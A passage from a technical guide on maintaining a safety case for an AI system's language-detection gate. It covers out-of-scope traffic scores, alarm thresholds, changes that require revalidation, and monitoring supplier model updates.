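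Automatically comparing inputs with the development data can also help. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a score for batches of images that runs from 0 (familiar) to 1 (out of scope). With a traffic-sign model, batches of German signs scored at most 0.11 and batches of house numbers at least 0.88. With a person detector, the out-of-scope images looked more like the familiar ones, and their batches scored only 0.43 to 0.47, while batches of familiar images scored at most 0.15.

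A similar score for text would probably be worse at detecting Galician among Portuguese messages than at detecting an unfamiliar script. If 3 percent of messages are out of scope, a batch of 50 contains only one or two of them, so the score would be better at detecting a large shift in traffic than a small group of users.

The operator also needs time to respond. Clymer and colleagues require the developer to act before the risk exceeds its limit, and use one month as a placeholder for the time a fix takes. If the limit in the example were twice the supported risk, the system would reach it when 4.8 percent of traffic was out of scope. If that share could grow by half a percentage point a month, the alarm should go off at 4.3 percent to leave a month for the fix.

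### Changes that should reopen the argument

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other physical AI systems, recommends that the safety case itself state which changes or observations require restrictions or new validation. For a language gate, the list should include at least these:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new identifier, threshold or label set | False admissions and false rejections in every tested language |
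| A new model, filter or round of safety training | Harm rates in the declared languages and in those the gate most often admits by mistake |
| A launch in a new country, or out-of-scope traffic above the alarm level | The language mix and the remainder claim |
| An unexpected language in the hand-checked samples | The gate's false admission rate for that language |
| New abilities for the model, such as sending email | The harm a falsely admitted message can now cause |

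Lee and colleagues point out that some of these changes come from suppliers, who can update a model without the system owner's control. Documentation may not help. *SITO* (2026) gives an example from a test of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial safety filter whose published model card describes a different system from the one customers use, with a separate version number. The service reports its version at the start of each test run, so an operator can log it and investigate when it changes. If a supplier provides no version number, an operator could detect many changes by running the same few thousand test messages every day.

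Before replacing an identifier, an operator can run the old and new ones side by side on real traffic. The gate's errors can differ only on messages that one version would admit and the other would reject, so people need to check only those. This comparison doesn't find errors that both versions make, so the operator still needs the regular samples. The operator can keep the old identifier in place until the checks are finished. If the supplier has already withdrawn it, the operator may have to restrict access.
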